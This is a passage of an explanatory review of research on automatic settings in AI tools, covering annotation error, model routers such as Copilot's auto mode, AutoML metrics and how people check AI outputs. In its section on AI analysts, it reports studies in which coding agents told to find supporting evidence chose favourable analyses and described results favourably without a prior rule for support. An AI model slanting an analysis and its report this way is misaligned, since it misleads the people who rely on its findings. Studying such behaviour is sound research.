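A model can label nearly everything correctly and still produce a false finding if its mistakes are mostly in one direction. Suppose a model labels 1,000 Conservative and 1,000 Labour sentences, and 300 from each party are right-wing. If its only mistakes are to label 50 other Conservative sentences right-wing, its accuracy is 97.5%. But it now counts 350 right-wing sentences for the Conservatives and 300 for Labour, a difference that is statistically significant on a standard test (p ≈ 0.02). The study found real cases like this. In one task, the models' labels scored as high as 96% on a standard measure of accuracy, yet 16% of the conclusions were wrong.

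The headline figure of 31% depends partly on how the study defines an error. It counts a conclusion as changed when the p-value crosses 0.05, so a result of 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with the model's labels is an error, although the two are practically the same. Error rates approached 70% near that threshold but remained substantial further away, so borderline cases don't fully explain the figure. The models tested are now old. Larger models made fewer errors, with diminishing returns, and a current model would probably do better than GPT-4o, but the study can't show by how much.

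Whether a prompt was detailed or brief, and whether it included examples, made almost no difference to the average error rate. Yet someone free to pick any tested combination of model and prompt could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, or 69.7% if limited to the seven best models. The average can stay the same even when individual results change, because rewording a prompt may correct one result and make another wrong.

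A dishonest researcher could exploit the variation in results between combinations of settings, but an honest one who tries a single combination still gets only one of the many possible results. Baumann and colleagues point out that many of the values used are defaults that researchers may not know about. However, their experiment varied only the model and the prompt.

They also tested 21 remedies, most of which combined the model's labels with a sample of human ones. Using only 100 human labels brought false positives down to around 10%. Statistical corrections could reduce them to the 5% expected at this significance level, but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Even with 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error rate was about 20%, because a sample of that size misses some real differences.

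Choosing the model that did best on a sample of human labels reduced errors by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o, which was the best choice in 49% of cases. Picking the best-known model by habit was therefore not a bad default, but even the best choice of model left a high error rate.

Few researchers seem to check the models they use. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on annotation with language models. Of the 85 that recommended it, more than half did not discuss validating the model.

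### Temperature and missing files

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing among possible next words or parts of words. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely ones. At zero it should always pick the most likely one, so people often assume it will give the same answer every time.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested this with a job a junior analyst might get. They gave six models 12 yearly files of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to write code that combined the files, identified people who had been reappointed, calculated a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, and tested whether the rate was related to the number of appointments. Cui and Alexander ran each model at four temperatures and with two ways of prompting, repeating each combination ten times, for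 480 attempts.

Results differed between runs even at a temperature of zero. Most runs led to the same conclusion a human analyst had reached, that there was no significant relationship, but the estimated slopes varied in size and direction, and a few runs could have led someone to report a significant result. The answers fell into clusters, which suggests that the models were analyzing the data in a handful of different ways. Temperature had no consistent effect on whether the code ran successfully.

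How the model was prompted sometimes made a large difference. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt when it received all five steps in one prompt, but none when it received them one at a time, because it kept getting a file path wrong at the second step. That failure was obvious, but code that ran to the end nearly always produced tables with the right columns and plausible values, whether or not the figures agreed with the human analyst's.

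Settings also interact in ways a user may not expect. GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature setting only when its built-in reasoning was switched off, so anyone who lowered the temperature to get steadier results also lost the reasoning. GPT-5-mini did not let users set the temperature.

How much of the material a tool reads may matter more than any of this, but there is much less evidence about it. Cui and Alexander mention that some models left out files, but not how often or how each omission affected the results. In this task, leaving out files would probably lower the reappointment rate. If the 2013 file is missing, for example, someone first appointed in 2013 and reappointed in 2016 looks like a new appointment. Missing files could explain why nearly all the model rates that differed from the human analyst's were too low, but so could other choices, such as how to sort records or treat missing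 names.

A reader of the finished chart could not tell if a year was missing. The same could happen when someone uploads a long report to a tool that reads only part of it, although this experiment did not test that.

### AI analysts that disagree

Human researchers also reach different conclusions from the same data. In one project, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin; 20 found a significant effect and 9 did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated this kind of exercise with AI agents, which write and run their own analysis code.

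The researchers used the referee data, data from an experiment on AI-assisted programming, and data from American election surveys. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but let the agents decide how to clean the data and which other variables to include. They used four models and five versions of the instructions. One version was neutral, others called the hypothesis plausible or implausible, and the most extreme openly encouraged the agent to search for an analysis that supported the hypothesis. Across nearly 5,000 runs, the conclusions often reversed between runs.

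The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most encouraging instructions by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and 66 for the programming experiment. Most of this difference came from telling the agent to look for support. Just describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

A second AI checked every run for invalid methods and rejected about a third, including more than half of those in which the AI had been told to find support. Excluding these runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Many of the remaining analyses were defensible on their own, so a reader who saw only one would have had little reason to object.

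The vendor of an analysis tool often writes part of the instructions, which users don't see. A phrase there such as "highlight any evidence of risk" could have much the same effect as a template heading for risk to life. But Bertran and colleagues studied instructions for statistical work, so their percentages may not apply to summaries of interviews.

Biased instructions can change an AI agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, data that 73 human teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent ran the analysis 20 times. Under neutral instructions, the agents' estimates were mostly close to the human teams' estimates, and only 10% of Claude Code's runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.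 When Claude Code was told to look for supporting results, 90% of its runs reached that conclusion, though its estimates hardly changed.

A careful analyst decides in advance what results would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and statistically significant. Under the biased instruction, Claude Code tended to omit such a rule and then describe the results favourably. Someone who checked only its calculations would have missed this.

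Studies differ on whether giving an agent an opinion changes its conclusions. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents to take the view of a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents chose different methods but reached much the same estimates and conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs on questions in political science, public health, psychology and biology, and they reported different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. The studies asked different questions and may have worded the beliefs differently, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. There is stronger evidence for concern about explicit requests for supporting evidence, which had large effects in both experiments that tried them.

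Some choices that affect results are so small that no one thinks of them as settings. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues recovered 1,120 analytical choices from their agents' work. About a third did not fit their prepared list of categories, and at least one of these changed a conclusion.

Alizadeh and colleagues asked two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce a published study. One of the surveys it used recorded household income as 999,996 when people gave no answer. The article did not explain how it handled that number, and an analyst who overlooks it would treat everyone who refused to answer as having an income of 999,996. The original code specified how to handle this and three other undocumented choices. With the code, both agents reproduced the results exactly. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the published figures exactly,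 but Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the results and Codex for 78%.

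## What automatic modes optimise

An automatic mode takes over the kind of choices that changed many of the results above. It picks the option that does best on a measure somebody chose, which could be accuracy, speed, cost or how busy the provider's servers are. The best option for the provider may not be the best one for the user.

### How a router picks a model

The simplest model router chooses between a strong model that is expensive to run and a weak one that is cheap. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a router can work. For each request, the router estimates the probability that the strong model would give a better answer than the weak one. It sends the request to the strong model if that probability reaches a cut-off, and to the weak model otherwise.

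Suppose a router chooses between two models for each of 100 requests, and an answer costs 10 cents from the strong model and 1 cent from the weak one. The router estimates the chance that the strong model would give a better answer at 5% for 40 of the requests, 20% for 30, 50% for 20 and 90% for 10. If these estimates are right, the strong model would give a better answer to 27 of the 100 requests.

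| Cut-off | Requests sent to the strong model | Total cost | Requests that miss out on a better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60 | $6.40 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 30 | $3.70 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | $1.90 | 18 |
| 1 | 0 | $1.00 | 27 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.3 saves $2.70, and six more requests get a worse answer than they could have had. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a better answer is worth. The strong model costs 9 cents more per request, so it pays for itself when the probability of a better answer, multiplied by the value of one, is at least 9 cents. Any cut-off therefore implies a price:

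value of a better answer = extra cost of the strong model ÷ cut-off

A cut-off of 0.3 implies that a better answer is worth 30 cents, and a cut-off of 0.1 implies that it is worth 90 cents. Thirty cents may be generous for someone who wants a synonym, but the router applies the same cut-off to a social worker whose summary could send somebody to a client's home, for whom 30 cents is far too low.

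Ong and colleagues trained their routers on about 65,000 votes by people who had compared answers from two anonymous models. The routers chose between a strong model, GPT-4, which cost roughly $24.70 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and a weak one, Mixtral, which cost $0.24. They also trained versions on extra comparisons judged by GPT-4. On 160 open-ended questions, the best of these recovered 80% of the quality gap between the two models while sending 31% of requests to GPT-4. Choosing at random would have required sending 78%.

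The method worked much less well on school maths problems, where the best router still had to send 63% of requests to GPT-4. Routers trained only on the votes did slightly worse than random choice on these problems, which the researchers attributed to how little they resembled the training data. Both models are long out of date, but the difficulty remains, and a router that saves money on everyday chat may do no better than random choice on a set of case notes.

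### What OpenAI's router learned from

OpenAI introduced a router in ChatGPT with GPT-5 and later withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the request needed tools, and explicit wishes such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on three signals: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

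Two of those signals depend on what users notice. Someone who doesn't notice that a fluent summary leaves out an important passage has no reason to switch models, and might even prefer that summary to a complete but duller one. The correctness signal could make up for this, but the system card doesn't explain how OpenAI measured correctness or how much weight it had.

### How Copilot's auto mode works

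Much more is public about the router in GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. GitHub's *Getting more from each token* explains that Copilot's auto mode tracks each model's availability, utilisation, speed, error rate and cost, and combines these with an estimate of what the task requires. A router called HyDRA produces that estimate, and researchers at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, describe it in detail (Garg, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026, *HyDRA*).

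HyDRA gives each message a score for how much reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use it calls for. Every available model has scores for the same four abilities, based on public benchmarks. The router then calculates how far each model falls short:

shortfall = sum over the four abilities of weight × max(0, need − capability)

A surplus in one ability cannot make up for a deficit in another. The router picks the cheapest model whose shortfall is within a set limit, even if a better model is available.

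Suppose a request needs 0.6 for reasoning and 0.5 for debugging, and a cheap model has 0.4 for each. With all weights set to 1, the model's shortfall is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The router skips this model if the limit is 0.24 and accepts it if the limit is 0.64.

Garg and colleagues tested both of those limits, and a very strict one, on 500 software problems from a public benchmark. The last column gives the saving compared with using only Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive model tested.

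| Choice of model | Problems solved | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Always Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 0% |
| HyDRA, limit 0.01 | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| HyDRA, limit 0.24 | 74.0% | 54.1% |
| HyDRA, limit 0.64 | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Always GPT-5.3 Codex | 73.4% | 57.3% |
| Always GPT-5.4-mini | 69.4% | 78.6% |

With the middle limit, HyDRA was good value compared with Sonnet but had only a small advantage over a sensible fixed choice on this benchmark. Using GPT-5.3 Codex for everything would have solved only three fewer of the 500 problems, for slightly less money. On a separate set of 8,040 real Copilot requests, GPT-5.3 Codex gave better results than HyDRA, though HyDRA saved considerably more money.

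HyDRA learned what tasks require from another AI model's scores. A cheap model and a strong model both answered each training request, and a third model scored the two answers. When the strong model scored higher, the difference became the "need" that HyDRA learned to predict. The third model's scores agreed only weakly with human judgements (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). HyDRA's predictions agreed somewhat better, at 0.40.

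The router reads at most 512 tokens, perhaps 400 words, and ignores earlier answers and the project's contents. It also chooses a model only at the start of a conversation and after Copilot condenses the history. Someone who asks an easy question and then a hard one may therefore stay on the model that suited the easy one. Restricting when the model can change is also meant to save money, because providers give a 90% discount on text that a model has already processed, and switching models forfeits it.

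### How well routers choose

Newer evaluations suggest that most routers perform about equally, and not very well. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. On one benchmark, the top 15 methods were within 0.23 percentage points of each other. One of the simplest methods, which finds similar questions in the training data and picks the model that did best on those, was consistently near the top.

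The best router on each benchmark was still 10 to 30 points less accurate than a perfect one, which would pick a model with the right answer whenever there was one. No one can build a perfect router, since that would require knowing in advance which answers are right. But Lu and colleagues found that real routers mostly learn which models are good overall and fail to identify the questions that a usually weaker model answers better. Using ten times more training data, together with other improvements, raised accuracy by an average of 1.24 points.

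*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 configurations on 800 questions. It compared each configuration's accuracy with that expected from choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in the proportion that would cost the same. No router beat random choice, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate.

This standard is higher than it sounds, because someone with results for 26 models had already picked the two models. Random choice from a whole catalogue does much worse. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on a pool of 33 models, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores from that comparison: 48.8 for a random model, 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for perfect choice. The best single model beat a random pick by about 19 points,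 and the best router added only about four more. Most of the benefit comes from knowing which models are good, and a short list can provide that without a router.

Wang and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less, so there is little to gain from using a router. They work for a company, Fastino Labs, but they report that the router they built themselves also did no better than random choice.

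Their test did not include the routers in ChatGPT or Copilot. *RouterArena* (2025), an earlier comparison, included GPT-5's router and ranked it seventh, attributing this to its restricted set of models. All of these studies use benchmark questions with known answers, so they are a better guide to how routers compare than to how often a router gives a poor result to somebody summarising an interview.

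### Which requests get the stronger model

Many people would expect a router to save the strong model for the hardest requests. Wang and colleagues show why a router designed to get the most correct answers for its budget will often do something else. They use a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a model's ability and the question's difficulty:

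chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

If the strong model has an ability of 2 and the weak one an ability of 0, the strong model is right 73% of the time on a question of difficulty 1 and the weak one 27%, a gain of 46 percentage points. On a very hard question (difficulty 5), the chances are 4.7% and 0.7%, a gain of only four points. The gain is equally small on a very easy question (difficulty −3). Paying for the strong model therefore improves accuracy most on questions of medium difficulty, so the router sends the hardest questions, as well as the easiest, to the weak model.

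This is sensible by the measure the router optimises. But the person with the hard question may get an almost certainly wrong answer from a model they would not have chosen. Wang and colleagues think most users would want the stronger model to try, but accept that this is a judgement. A benchmark that marks both models' answers as wrong also doesn't measure whether one is much closer to the truth.

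A similar incentive favours routers that avoid using the strong model for long answers, because these cost more and each still counts as only one correct answer. When Wang and colleagues used the strong model only for the fifth of questions with the shortest answers, accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than when they used it for the hardest fifth, at 1.5% of the price. Five of the 14 commercial configurations tended to send questions with longer answers to cheaper models, even though those questions were usually harder. If the same holds for analysis tools, a one-line query about a document could get a better model than a request for a full report on it.

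### Whose costs count

A provider may prefer a cheap model even when that model wastes the user's time. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses this mathematically, assuming that a user whose request fails can either try again or give up. If the user always tries again, the provider's expected cost is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds, and the user's expected wait is the length of one attempt divided by the same chance.

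Suppose a standard model costs 1 cent per attempt, takes 30 seconds and succeeds 20% of the time, while a reasoning model costs 10 cents, takes a minute and succeeds 80% of the time.

| | Provider's expected cost | User's expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 cents | 30 ÷ 0.2 = 150 seconds |
| Reasoning model | 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 cents | 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75 seconds |

The standard model saves the provider money, but the user would wait half as long with the reasoning model. Mahmood also shows that if users are unlikely to cancel their subscriptions, a provider can profit from slowing its models down to discourage use. This result is theoretical and isn't evidence of whether any company does this.

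Mahmood assumes that users know when an answer has failed. But someone who hasn't listened to a recording may not notice that its summary is faulty. If they don't notice, they won't try again, and the standard model costs the provider 1 cent instead of 5, which makes it even more attractive to the provider.

In its post on auto mode, GitHub says, "The goal is not to trade quality for cost". Garg and colleagues are more candid in their ethics statement, writing that HyDRA "trades a small expected-quality reduction for substantial cost savings" for users who did not explicitly choose a model. They add that users can still pick a model themselves.

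The evidence that HyDRA doesn't harm users comes from a 14-day experiment with nearly a million Copilot users in each group. Compared with the previous automatic mode, HyDRA reduced the median time to finish a response by 6.4% and errors per turn by 17.7%. Users also sent 1.7% more messages, possibly because they found Copilot more useful or because they had to ask again. The reported measures cover speed, reliability, engagement and cost, but not whether the answers were right.

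GitHub's costs stayed roughly flat because the extra messages offset the lower cost per message. The researchers also estimate a saving of 7–20%, but only relative to using the flagship model for everyone.

Who benefits from a cheaper model depends on who pays for it. GitHub explained in *Copilot Student GPT-5.3-Codex removal from model picker* (2026) that auto mode helps it keep the student plan free. Students could no longer select GPT-5.3-Codex, although auto mode could still give it to them. Two months later, auto became the only option on the free and student plans, as GitHub announced in *Changes to model selection for Free and Student plans* (2026). That seems a reasonable condition for a free service, but a student who gets a weak answer cannot check within Copilot whether a particular stronger model would have done better.

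### What "Auto" has meant in Copilot

GitHub has changed what its auto mode optimises without changing the name. In the September 2025 preview, auto chose models by availability, and GitHub promised to take the user's task into account later (*Auto model selection for Copilot in VS Code in public preview*). It began doing so in the code editor VS Code in May 2026, according to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026). For a while, what auto optimised also depended on the editor. GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* said that auto considered the task in VS Code but only reliability and availability in other editors, such as Eclipse and Xcode.

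In autumn 2025, auto mode did not look at the problem when it chose a model. A developer who concluded from using it then that it was bad at hard problems would have misunderstood the feature, as would one who took "auto" to mean "the best model for this". People often take a default as a recommendation, as the organ donation and pension experiments found, and a label like "Auto" probably sometimes has the same effect. Romain Masseboeuf, an engineer at the tyre maker Michelin, notes that auto mode also had a "10% off" badge in the menu (Masseboeuf, 2026, *Why we turned Copilot's Auto mode off by default*). The badge is a hint that cost plays a part.

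ChatGPT uses a router to choose between models, but many users mistakenly thought GPT-5 was a single model. Some who learned otherwise suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them, according to Goldman (2025) in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*.

Copilot shows which model answered. Users see it in the chat when they hover over a response, in the terminal when they use the command-line version, and at the end of the response when they use the cloud agent. This is useful to someone who knows the models, but it does not explain why the router chose that one or what the alternatives were. Garg and colleagues built a display of the four task scores for VS Code, but only for internal use. Masseboeuf found the same scores in a log file that the command-line version keeps on the user's computer, where few people will look for them.

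When GitHub made auto mode the only option on free plans, it removed the "Preview" label from models released by Microsoft, saying users no longer needed it to make decisions. Auto mode can also give people on individual plans models that are still under evaluation, unless they turn this off.

In October 2026, GitHub (2026) announced Copilot Fusion, which combines auto mode with a system that lets several models work on one task. A cheap model may write a draft that another model accepts or passes to a stronger one, or one model may review another's draft. Users choose between Standard, High and Max, which describe what they are getting more clearly than "Auto" did. They pay for every model that Fusion uses. When two or three models contribute to an answer, though, readers can infer less from a model's name about where an error came from.

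### Automated machine learning

Automated machine learning applies the same approach to tables of data. A user uploads a table and names the column to predict. The tool sets aside some records for validation, trains many models on the rest, and keeps the one with the best validation score.

Which model is "best" depends on the metric. If 100 of 10,000 case records concern a child at serious risk, a model that always answers "no" is right about the other 9,900. It is 99% accurate but finds none of the children at risk. A model that finds 80 of the 100 and raises 200 false alarms is less accurate, at 97.8%.

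| | Always "no" | Model with false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Children at risk found | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 |
| Total errors | 100 | 220 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 89.0% |

A tool that maximises accuracy will keep the useless model. Maximising balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model gets right, would reverse the choice.

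Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed child and a false alarm. If missing a child is k times as bad as a false alarm, the first model's errors add up to 100k and the second model's to 20k + 200. The second model is better whenever k is greater than 2.5, and few social workers would put it that low. A tool cannot infer k from the table, so unless the user supplies it, the choice of metric sets its value for them.

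Choosing the right metric does not make the winning score reliable. Suppose a tool tries 100 models that are all equally good and will be right 80% of the time on new data. It tests them on 500 validation records. Chance alone moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

If a tool tests 100 models that are each right 80% of the time, and their scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, the highest score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or roughly 84.5%. The tool picks the model with that score, so a user will expect it to be right 84.5% of the time when it will be right only 80% of the time. In practice the gap is usually smaller, because models tested on the same records tend to make the same mistakes. It grows as the tool tries more models or has fewer records to test them on.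 The remedy is to test the chosen model once more on records that weren't used to choose it.

Router evaluations have the same problem. Wang and colleagues report that some of their idealised routers scored higher than the strongest single model, which they attribute to tuning the routers on the test questions. HyDRA's best result in the table above, which GitHub highlights in a chart, could be another example. HyDRA beat Sonnet by six problems out of 500, apparently at the best of many limits tried on the same problems. Garg and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in quality between HyDRA and Sonnet at any limit.

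### When an automatic mode is the better choice

Many ChatGPT users knew too little about the models to choose well from the old menu, but none of these evaluations compared routers with people choosing for themselves. The closest comparison is in *LLMRouterBench*, where choosing randomly among 33 models scored 23 points below the best router. Users would probably do better than random, since they have heard of some models and not others.

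People also forget to change models, and a router removes the need to remember. GitHub's announcement of Fusion quotes an engineer at the telecoms company AT&T, who says developers there would pick a powerful model for a complex task and then leave it on for everyday work. This is a customer's testimonial, but it fits the search engine experiment, in which many people kept a setting because they had forgotten about it.

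The case is similar for automated machine learning. A beginner might train and test one model on the same records, which can overstate its performance far more than picking the best of 100 validation scores. A tool that always sets records aside for testing avoids that mistake. If the metric also suits the problem, the model the tool selects could easily be better than the beginner's.

Michelin's administrators, by contrast, changed the default for new Copilot chats in September 2026 from auto mode to GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the cheapest models available to its staff. Before writing about the change, Masseboeuf had spent three days sending about 700 requests to auto mode. He also gave six small programming tasks to Luna, Sonnet 5 and auto mode, three times each, and used scripts to check whether each result was right. Few users would run such tests, and nobody can write a script that checks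 whether an interview summary is right.

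## How well people check outputs when the raw data is available

A social worker who still has the recording of a one-hour visit could check the interview summary against it before filing the summary. But playing back the whole recording would take an hour, and the authority probably bought the tool to save that time.

### When checking pays

A check is worth making when

chance of an error × chance that the check finds it × loss avoided > verification cost

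The verification cost is the time, effort and skill it takes to check an output against the raw data.

Suppose a tool summarizes recorded visits, 5% of its summaries contain a serious mistake, and dealing with the consequences of each one takes ten hours. A worker can check a summary against their memory of the visit or listen to the whole recording. If the tool links each statement to a moment in the recording, they can also replay only the passages behind the most serious statements.

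| Check | Time needed | Chance of finding the mistake | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with memory | 4 minutes | 60% | 0.05 × 0.6 × 600 = 18 minutes |
| Listen to the whole recording | 60 minutes | 95% | 0.05 × 0.95 × 600 = 28.5 minutes |
| Replay linked passages | 5 minutes | 80% | 0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 minutes |

Listening to the whole recording finds the most mistakes but takes twice as much time as it saves. If the tool has no links, the worker's best option is to rely on memory, which misses 40% of the serious mistakes. An over-reliance rate of 40% can therefore result from a sensible decision about time rather than bias.

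People can also get this calculation wrong because they have to guess how often the tool errs, and someone who over-trusts it will guess too low. If the worker believes that only 1% of summaries contain a serious mistake, the expected saving from comparing with memory drops to 3.6 minutes, and a four-minute check doesn't seem worth doing. The loss may also fall on someone else, such as a client who gets an alarming visit because of a false record and gains nothing from the time the worker saved.

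The formula does not account for the time lost when a worker "corrects" a summary that was right. If the worker wrongly changes 2% of the correct summaries, and each such change wastes 100 minutes, the expected saving from every check falls by about two minutes.

### Mazes with a suggested exit

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people behave as if they weighed the effort of checking against its benefits in this way. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people accept wrong AI answers just as often when the AI explains itself. Vasconcelos's team suspected that checking those explanations took about as much work as doing the task. For example, checking a calorie estimate broken down by ingredient requires guessing the calories in each ingredient.

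In five studies, 731 online participants received mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. In some versions, the program also highlighted the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, that path always went through a wall.

People who saw only the suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path to the exit made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest ones, which were the hardest to solve alone. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any size, presumably because following them through a maze is tedious. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

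In another version, the program coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, but they faced only about 45 between them, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. Still, if over-reliance nearly disappears when a mistake is easy to see, it is unlikely to be an unavoidable flaw in human thinking.

The last study measured how much people valued the highlighted path by letting them give up part of their pay for it. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for it in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

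Mazes suit this theory unusually well because a path through a wall proves that the AI's suggestion is wrong. An AI's explanation of a summary rarely contains such proof, and if the summary omits a passage, there is nothing to highlight. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were better than real ones, and that mazes are a low-stakes task that some participants enjoyed.

### Emissions figures next to their source

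Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task much closer to office work. Their 2,784 participants, US residents recruited online, each looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. The table and the rules for a valid figure were on the same screen. The researchers wrote the AI's figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make with such tables.

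For the first three tables, each group saw either all correct or all wrong suggestions. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four wrong and three correct, and the main results come from those seven.

| Mistake in the suggestion | What a reader had to do | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Compare the figure with the table | 82% |
| Figure for another year or category | Check the row and column | About 77% |
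| Figure that broke the rules | Understand and apply the rules | 31% |

Participants accepted about a third of the wrong suggestions, assuming that wrong years and wrong categories count as separate kinds of mistake and that each kind appeared once among the seven tables. Acceptance varied widely around that average. Anyone can spot a wrong digit by comparing it with the table, but a figure that breaks the rules can match the table exactly, for example when it covers only some of a company's sites. Having the raw data on the screen did not help people who did not know what to look for.

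The same lack of knowledge led people to reject a correct figure. The AI's suggestion for the technology company BlackBerry was right, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly. More effort would probably not have helped the other 79% much, because studying the table for longer would not have taught them the accounting rule.

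People did not seem to slow down when a suggestion was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones.

### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes

Half the participants in the emissions experiment could win a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus made no clear difference. The incentive was much smaller than in the maze experiment, which may explain why the results differed. A participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence for ten tables, or less than a penny per table, while the maze players earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Also, if participants did not understand the rules, no bonus could have helped them much with the figures that broke the rules.

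Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start also made no clear difference to how people judged the other seven. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already had firm views about AI or judged each figure separately.

A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, though they also rejected fewer correct figures.

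Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had answered the attitude questions. Attitudes were also not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. The mix of suggestions favoured sceptics too, because four of the seven were wrong. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, sceptics would have far more correct outputs to reject by mistake and far fewer errors to catch, so their accuracy advantage could shrink or reverse.

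### Having to type the correction

The emissions experiment also varied how much work it took to reject a wrong figure. Some participants only had to mark it as incorrect, while others also had to type the right one. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues write that requiring a correction "reduced human engagement" and made people accept more wrong suggestions.

The full results are less alarming. People who had to type the right figure made fewer corrections and, in the unadjusted comparison, accepted more wrong suggestions. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. After adjusting for participants' characteristics and time spent, the researchers found no difference in accuracy. In the body of the paper, they describe only "a weak tendency" to avoid work by reporting fewer errors.

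A small example shows how more missed errors and higher accuracy can go together. There were four wrong suggestions and three correct ones. Suppose having to type made people miss 3 percentage points more of the errors. For accuracy still to rise by 2 points, needless corrections would have to fall by nearly 9 points:

(3 × 8.7 − 4 × 3) ÷ 7 ≈ 2

So the extra work may have deterred more bad corrections than good ones. Someone who has to find the right figure in the table might notice that the AI's figure was already correct.

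Part of the improvement may also be luck. The BlackBerry figure seems to have been one of the three correct suggestions, and most people wrongly rejected it. Anything that discourages corrections will make more people accept that figure, which raises their accuracy even if they understand the table no better.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. For a regulator who mainly fears false emissions figures, missing more errors could be a worse result even if total accuracy rises. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that making corrections harder changes which mistakes people make. It had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy.

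### How data analysts look for mistakes

An AI-generated data analysis takes more work to check than a single figure, because there are several steps between the raw data and the answer. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, illustrate this with an invented online shop. An analyst asks an AI assistant how many items bought in November were returned. The analyst means different products, of which there are two, but the assistant counts every unit and answers five. The code runs and the explanation sounds sensible, so the mistake is easy to miss.

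Gu's team watched 22 professional analysts check AI-generated analyses of real-world datasets. The analysts could read the AI's explanation and code, and could search and sort the data at each intermediate step, but they could not ask the AI further questions.

The analysts often began by working out what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they looked at the data to see whether the results made sense. Many then went back and forth between the tables and the code, using each to understand the other.

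This is a natural order, but an analyst who looks closely at the data only after noticing something odd in the procedure may never do so if the procedure seems fine. For example, code that averages the incomes in the immigration survey mentioned earlier would look reasonable to someone who had not seen the 999,996s that stand for missing answers.

Gu and colleagues studied behaviour rather than error rates, and AI assistants have changed a great deal since. Their observations are best read as a record of how experienced people checked outputs when they had every intermediate table and were expecting to check.

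### Puzzles with a chatbot

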